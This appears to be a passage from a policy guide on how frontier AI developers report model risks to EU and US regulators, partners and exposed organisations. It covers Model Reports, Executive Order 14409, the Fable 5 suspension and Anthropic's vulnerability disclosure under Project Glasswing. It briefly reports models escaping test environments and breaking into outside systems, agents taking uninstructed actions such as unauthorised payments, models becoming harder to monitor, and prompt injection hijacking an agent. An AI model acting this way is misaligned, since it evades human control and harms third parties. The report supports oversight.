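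Independent evaluators must also test the model, with enough access, information and time. Samwald and colleagues say 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

It can also do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, meaning that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, opens no materially different route to harm, and has no known feature that would raise the risk. The exemption spares companies from repeating the process for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. But the developer decides whether its model qualifies, and the AI Office sees the reasoning only in the Model Report.

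### When everything is due

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. Only national security law can justify redactions. The signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape, but need not contain the test results. The AI Office may therefore have the signatory's conclusion for up to three weeks before it receives the supporting evidence.

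The table below shows the deadlines for a hypothetical developer that has no framework yet. The developer approves a training run above the threshold on 1 March 2027 and launches the model on 1 September.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notice to the Commission, two weeks after the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold |
| 12 April 2027 | Company approval of the framework, four weeks after the notice (and in any case two weeks before launch) |
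| 19 April 2027 | AI Office access to the framework, five business days after approval |
| 1 September 2027 | Model Report, or an interim report |
| 22 September 2027 | Full Model Report, if the developer used the 15-day delay |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the developer's most capable |

The developer does not have to update the report after six months if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe or safer. But the developer must update it earlier whenever it has reason to believe its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or near miss. It must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing a change that undermines the justification. Updates must reach the AI Office within five business days of the company's internal approval.

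This timetable does not require the AI Office to approve the model. A company can file its report on launch day and release the model an hour later, before any official has read it.

The report is due when a model is launched on the EU market, so a limited preview for American partners would not normally require one. Supplying the same preview to a European bank for use in its business probably would, even if it were free, because the Act's definition of a market launch does not depend on payment.

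### Incident reports and the public summary

Under Commitment 9, signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The time limit runs from the moment the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
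- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which might not meet California's definition of an incident, would have to be reported as a cyberattack within five days. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

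The public gets much less information than the regulator. Under Commitment 10, signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A Model Report summary describes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, and the company can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken a safeguard. If the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company need not publish anything about it under this measure. A company that also operates in California has to publish a transparency report there, and can probably use much of the same text.

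The Code's separate Transparency chapter covers technical documentation, which the AI Office receives only on request (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The chapter also covers information for companies that build on the model.

### Developers that have not signed

A developer outside the Code has the same four duties under Article 55 but need not produce a Model Report. Instead, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its own measures with those in the Code. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. A non-signatory would therefore be wise to have most of the contents of a Model Report ready.

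The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. When the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it promised Model Reports but had to find its own way to comply with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies can sign later, so anyone judging a particular developer should check the current list.

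The Code requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts, with the exceptions above, but the AI Act is less strict. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". This difference could lead to a dispute, since a non-signatory could argue that good internal testing is enough. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges these developers to use outside experts.

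### The Commission's powers and its first requests

Before August 2026, the Commission largely relied on developers to grant access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access.

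Since 2 August the Commission has had three main powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can require documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines.

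The AI Office sent its first requests within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date seems more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents model developers and followed the process closely. Although the letters were titled "Simple request for information", Article 91 obliges developers to supply what the Commission asks for.

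Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after launch. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead connects the figure of 30 with the first set. A request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

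OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports this in *AI must remain under human direction*, citing Euronews, and notes that her own outlet did not verify it.

The same incidents have opened a dispute about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers cited by Constantin think it does not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Virkkunen holds that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the text gives her view some support. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development, and the recital on testing calls for evaluations "prior to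 its first placing on the market". The exemption does not help a company whose model was already on the market when it escaped. It is unsettled whether the Act covers an unreleased model, and whether the Commission can evaluate models before release, as Stan (2026) claims in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Signatories have a weaker case for relying on the exemption, because they promised to report serious incidents along the entire life cycle.

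The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen called such requests the first step and said investigations could follow. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a finding of non-compliance, a fine or a restriction on any model.

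Under draft procedural rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart the AI Office's five-year limitation period for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

### What confidential filing achieves and what it costs

The case for confidentiality is that companies can be more candid when attackers and competitors cannot read the report. The Act requires officials to protect what they receive, so a developer has less reason to leave out sensitive details. The AI Office can also compare different companies' reports and notice, for instance, that one tested for a danger its rivals ignored.

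But an official who reads a Model Report depends largely on what the developer chose to test and how it described the results. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Events in 2026 support their argument. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Confidentiality does not cause that problem, but it means that fewer people can notice an error or omission in a report.

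The public summary is as hard for outsiders to check as a Californian one, but the AI Office can compare it with the full report. The new whistleblower and complaint channels that Mätzler mentions help the regulator learn more but do not make the reports more public.

The Code's main provision for outside scrutiny applies after launch. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. Evaluators can show the public that a Model Report was wrong, but only after people have started using the model.

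## Briefing governments and giving them early access

No US federal law requires a developer to file a report on a frontier model before releasing it. American officials learn about unreleased models because developers brief them or let them try the model, and a June 2026 executive order sets out how this should work. Such an order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself impose duties on private companies. Yet that month the government got one developer to switch off two models within hours and another to narrow a launch.

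### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final version allows the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 days in an earlier version.

Section 3 deals with frontier models. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had until 1 August to set up the following procedure:

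1. The agencies create a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities, and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials.
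3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days of government access come before the developer releases the model to partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes them as coming before the developer releases the model "more broadly", which a reader could take to mean the public launch. A developer that gives its partners three weeks should therefore expect government access to start about seven weeks before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum and the order sets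 no minimum, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would still be within the wording.

A company can work out whether it has crossed the compute thresholds in California or Europe, but it has to ask whether its model is covered under a classified benchmark. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and a developer may learn that its model is covered without learning which result led to that decision.

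The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded from the deadlines and the choice of agencies that the policy focuses more on cybersecurity and national security than on AI safety in general.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities, but they depend on the defence agencies whose work they would be checking.

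The Federation also wants public criteria for trusted partners. The order has none, so applicants have no published standard to meet. This affects more than the big technology companies, because another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Developers also have reasons to want more detail. The order promises protection for confidential information and intellectual property, but Latham & Watkins notes that it leaves the terms open. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. It does not address whether the public could obtain a company's submissions under freedom of information law, or whether the government could later use them against the company. A developer should settle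 both points in writing before it submits anything.

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This clause does not remove powers that agencies have under other laws, such as export controls. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer cannot sue on the grounds that officials broke their own procedure.

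### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time but has kept it secret. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covers. As of early December the administration does not appear to have published it.

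There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score below the threshold. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker, because it would not help anyone cheat to know what a developer has to hand over, how the two sides choose partners or whether a developer can object.

While the framework stays secret, readers can learn very little from a company's claim that it "followed the federal framework". They can learn more by asking what the company gave the government, on what date and for how long.

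### Classified briefings of congressional staff

Congressional staff received classified briefings in April 2026, two months before the order. Anthropic announced its Mythos model the same month. The model's hacking abilities alarmed officials, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners under Project Glasswing.

The briefings are on record, but their content is secret. Classification lets staff with a security clearance hear how an attack works, which no company would put in a system card. But they cannot repeat it to constituents or to outside experts who could tell them whether the account is plausible.

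### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

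In this case, the government disclosed too little. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the company's account, officials seemed worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Almost everything outsiders know about the reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small, so they cannot tell whether the suspension was proportionate.

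One lesson developers can still take from the case is to tell officials about known weaknesses in the briefing. If officials already have a list of the ways testers got around the safeguards, and of what an attacker would gain from each, they can compare a report of another jailbreak with that list and are less likely to be alarmed by it.

The second is about access. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality overnight. A company that can separate its users by country, or by the kind of task they do, can offer the government a narrower restriction.

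### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, two weeks after the directive, it announced only the limited preview. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The same article quotes an Axios report that the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch on 8 July. The government's request therefore delayed general access by at least twelve days.

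OpenAI's account of its briefing mentions only the company's plans and the models' capabilities, although officials may also have received test results and information about known weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, a weaker claim than press reports that officials approved each one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as entities vetted by the government. The public documents do not show whether OpenAI asked for permission or only shared the list.

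The Anthropic and OpenAI cases both came before the framework's August deadline, so they are better evidence of how officials acted without finished rules than of how the framework works.

### Testing by CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute

Like the NSA, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests frontier models. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its new name follows a September 2026 order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions CAISSI's experience of running secure tests of models and their safeguards. In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed that uses sequestered data, meaning test material kept away from developers. A model cannot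 have learned the answers in training, so a good score is better evidence of real ability.

Under Executive Order 14409, however, NIST has only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce. A developer may therefore deal with the NSA about whether its model is covered and with CAISSI about broader tests. The developer should not assume that the two agencies share what they learn with each other.

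The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. It relies on developers' cooperation because no British law gives it a right to access unreleased models. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026.

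That month the US government reportedly asked developers to let it test new models first. If a developer agrees and keeps its launch date, the British testers have less time. A team that gets a model a week before launch, instead of the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice, will have to drop many of its tests. The developer could instead postpone the launch or let both countries' institutes test at once, though testing at once would not meet the US request.

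The order also leaves unclear whether a foreign government's institute counts as a trusted partner. If so, AISI would normally get a covered model only after the American window has closed. Conner considers it an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments altogether.

The case for letting the US government test models first is that most leading developers are American, and every additional copy or login creates another chance of a leak. But a second team with different methods can find failures that the first missed. British hospitals and banks will face the same attacks as American ones, and a government that cannot test a model has to rely on what the developer or the US government tells it.

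### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises it, each of them promises four layers of control:

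- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, for example for cyber and biological risks, and stop them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of the team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to the government or the public. Illinois, by contrast, will require developers to publish a summary of their audits starting in 2028.

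In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the following milestones from the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
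|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls; aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord is still nonbinding despite these deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting on time.

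The schedule is also awkward, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The parties have not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), so an auditor hired in December will not know exactly what to check. The companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and have stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

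### Voluntary cooperation or licensing in practice

The administration's case rests mainly on the text of the order, which twice uses the word "voluntary" and rules out licensing. The order's opening section also rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the accord leaves the companies to police themselves. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt.

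Critics reply that the government does not need a permit system if companies are afraid to refuse its requests. Conner, writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

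Their main evidence is the order of events. The government suspended Anthropic's models on 12 June, OpenAI narrowed its launch at the government's request on 26 June, and officials cleared the wider release on 8 July. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but he cites no threat against OpenAI, which also had ordinary commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

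The Anthropic case may not show how other companies would fare, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and may have treated it more harshly than it would a competitor. Conner sees that possibility as part of the danger. He gives hypothetical examples in which the government names one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and refuses the other, or holds back a model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. While the criteria are secret, outsiders would struggle to notice favoritism like this.

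The developers' position has shifted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order as an important step when Trump signed it. After the June directive, Anthropic objected to the procedure but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

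Conner writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for legislation, because a later president can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them.

On this evidence the order is voluntary in law, but a developer whose model worries the government would be wise to treat a request for delay as a condition of release. That developer has fewer protections than a licence applicant, who can usually expect published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and some way to appeal. Anthropic had none of these when the letter arrived. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects that early review and the trusted-partner system could become mandatory in practice.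 If that happens without a statute, developers will have the burdens of a licensing system with few of its protections.

### What a government briefing should contain

No published US rule prescribes the content of a pre-release briefing. To decide whether to ask for a delay, officials need more than plans and capabilities. A useful briefing covers at least:

- the exact version of the model, how it differs from the one the public will get, and which safeguards were active in the tests;
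- the planned dates for internal use, partner access and public launch, and the last day on which the company can still change them;
- the results of all tests for dangerous capabilities, with and without safeguards, including unfavourable and unfinished ones;
- known ways around the safeguards, what an attacker gains from each, and which of them still work;
- incidents and near misses during training, testing and internal use;
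- who gets access first, in which countries, and how precisely the company can restrict access if officials ask;
- which outsiders tested the model, for how long and with what access;
- how the company protects the model's weights against theft;
- what the company does not know, and what finding would make it stop the release;
- which other governments have the model or the same information.

Developers can use incident guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable risk of such an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) gives examples that include contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorised payments. According to The Vanguard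 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to report both kinds of event voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

A briefing limited to this definition would leave out attacks that hijack the agent. The guidance counts an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. Such an attack is not a control incident even if the agent then breaks into a hospital's network, so the developer should report it separately.

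The developer should put the main points in writing, date them and record who received them. An unclassified version lets officials share the essentials with Congress, allied governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. If a later test changes one of the answers, the developer should send the same people a correction before the launch, because they may have agreed to the release based on the old result. When officials request a delay or a restriction, the developer should ask them to state in writing which risk concerns them and what evidence would satisfy them.

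## Telling partners, customers and organisations exposed to the risk

A developer that doesn't disclose a model's risks can harm its customers, its partners and organisations that never use the model. A bank building a chatbot on the model needs to know where it fails. A security firm testing the model before launch needs to know what could go wrong during a test. A hospital that doesn't use the model still needs to know what attackers may soon be able to do. EU law entitles the bank to documentation, but the security firm and the hospital depend mostly on contracts and on the developer's willingness to warn them.

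### Companies that build on the model

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, keep it up to date and make it available to them. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The requirement applies whether or not a model poses systemic risk, but open-source models without systemic risk are exempt if their weights, architecture and usage information are public.

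The documentation must also contain at least the items in the European Commission's *ANNEX XII*:

- the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools, instructions, software and hardware needed for integration;
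- the type and origin of the training and test data, and how the developer curated them.

None of these items covers test results, known failures or safeguards, so a developer could complete the list without mentioning that its model often gets drug doses wrong. The general requirement fills much of this gap, because a company building a tool for nurses cannot understand the model's limitations without knowing about these errors. But the Act does not say how detailed a "good understanding" has to be, and developers may protect their trade secrets.

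Contracts usually add terms on permitted uses, data handling, confidentiality and liability, but these do not necessarily give the customer any information about risk. A customer that depends on a model should also ask for prompt warning of newly discovered failures and for notice before the developer changes or withdraws the model. The customer also needs a fallback, because notice is not always possible. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight.

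### What early testers may say and need to know

Confidentiality terms often protect the tester as well as the developer. When Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, the partners asked for such terms. They wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them, according to CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. Quartz (2026) reported that the original rules kept findings inside the programme. A bank that found a flaw in common software was therefore not free to warn a competitor that used it.

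Anthropic relaxed the rules in mid-May. Partners may now say they take part, and may share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, software maintainers, the media and the public. They must still follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which means allowing time for a fix and holding back details that would help an attacker. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, from Rep. Gottheimer's office, presents the change as a response to the congressman's letter. However, Quartz dates the letter to 18 May, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the change the week before.

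The change was mainly about flaws in other people's software. A tester may also find a problem with the model itself, such as a safeguard that fails, and the developer has more reason to keep that quiet. In the rules of its public bug-bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for finding flaws, Anthropic asks participants not to tell any third party that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. Read literally, "third party" includes a regulator. These rules do not automatically apply to pre-release testers, but testers should look for a similar clause in their own contracts. They should ask for a written right to report serious safety concerns to an authority at any time, and to publish after a fixed period. Without that right, they may have to rely on whistleblower laws, which protect a company's employees better than outside firms.

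To work safely, testers also need to know which version of the model they have, which safeguards are active, and whom to call at night to shut it down. Because models escaped from test environments in 2026, the developer should disclose any earlier escape attempts and explain how to isolate the model. Testers should also ask who can read their prompts, since the prompts may expose weaknesses in the testers' own software.

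### What Anthropic found with Mythos Preview

The Mythos case is the best example so far of a developer trying to protect organisations that would never use its model. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, but within a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they affected every major operating system and web browser.

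One flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

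Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make the model generally available. More than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched then, according to a letter from US lawmakers on Rep. Latta's website. Anyone with a comparable model could have found some of them.

Most of these claims come from Anthropic, which benefits if its model looks powerful, but outsiders have confirmed some of them. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' point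 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That makes Mythos less special but strengthens the case for a warning, because a hospital is in more danger if two companies have such a model.

### How Project Glasswing chose its members

Anthropic started with eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the public first heard of the programme. Anthropic promised up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and gave 4 million dollars to open-source security groups.

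On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group covered power, water and healthcare, sectors hardly represented in the first group. Anthropic chose members mainly because an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. Members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

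No single hospital serves 100 million people, so this criterion favours hospital software companies. That is partly sensible because a vendor can write one fix for thousands of hospitals, but each hospital still has to install it.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider three-tier programme, described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers can apply for the first tier. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation.

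### From discovery to publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, gives them time to fix it and publishes the details later. For open-source software, Anthropic's usual process has five steps:

1. A Claude model finds a possible flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
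3. Anthropic sends the report to the maintainers, with a suggested fix if it has one.
4. The maintainers write and release a patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the details.

When Anthropic cannot yet publish a finding about a software flaw, it posts a hash, a string of characters computed from the text of the finding. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text when it posted the hash. Users cannot tell from the hash which program has the flaw, so it does not warn them.

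The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to the count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 percent, though the true share is probably higher because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Outside firms had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, which may therefore include false alarms, although some maintainers had requested unchecked reports.

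Even so, the deadlines are getting shorter. The table compares Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with the rules of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The account of Project Zero's rules comes from Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

| | Anthropic, reports made in 2026 | Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero |
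|---|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | Same as above |
| Flaws that attackers already exploit | 7 days | 7 days | Separate Google policy |
| Wait between patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days | None |

Anthropic can grant a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, and it has also been flexible in practice. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

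Both companies argue that a flaw no longer stays secret for 90 days, because someone else's model will find it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, replies that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* gives some support to the shorter deadline. It reports that the maintainers of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, either fixed flaws within one to three weeks or missed the 90-day deadline altogether. But a shorter deadline doesn't help a project that has no staff to fix the flaw, and after it passes, attackers can read about a flaw that users have no way to patch.

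### Who was left out

At first, several large American banks had access to Mythos, but European banks did not. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have it, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. The French developer Mistral began working on a rival tool for banks without access, PYMNTS reported in *Mistral Plans Cybersecurity Tool for Banks Cut off From Mythos* (2026). Smaller American banks also had to wait, although larger ones passed some findings on to them.

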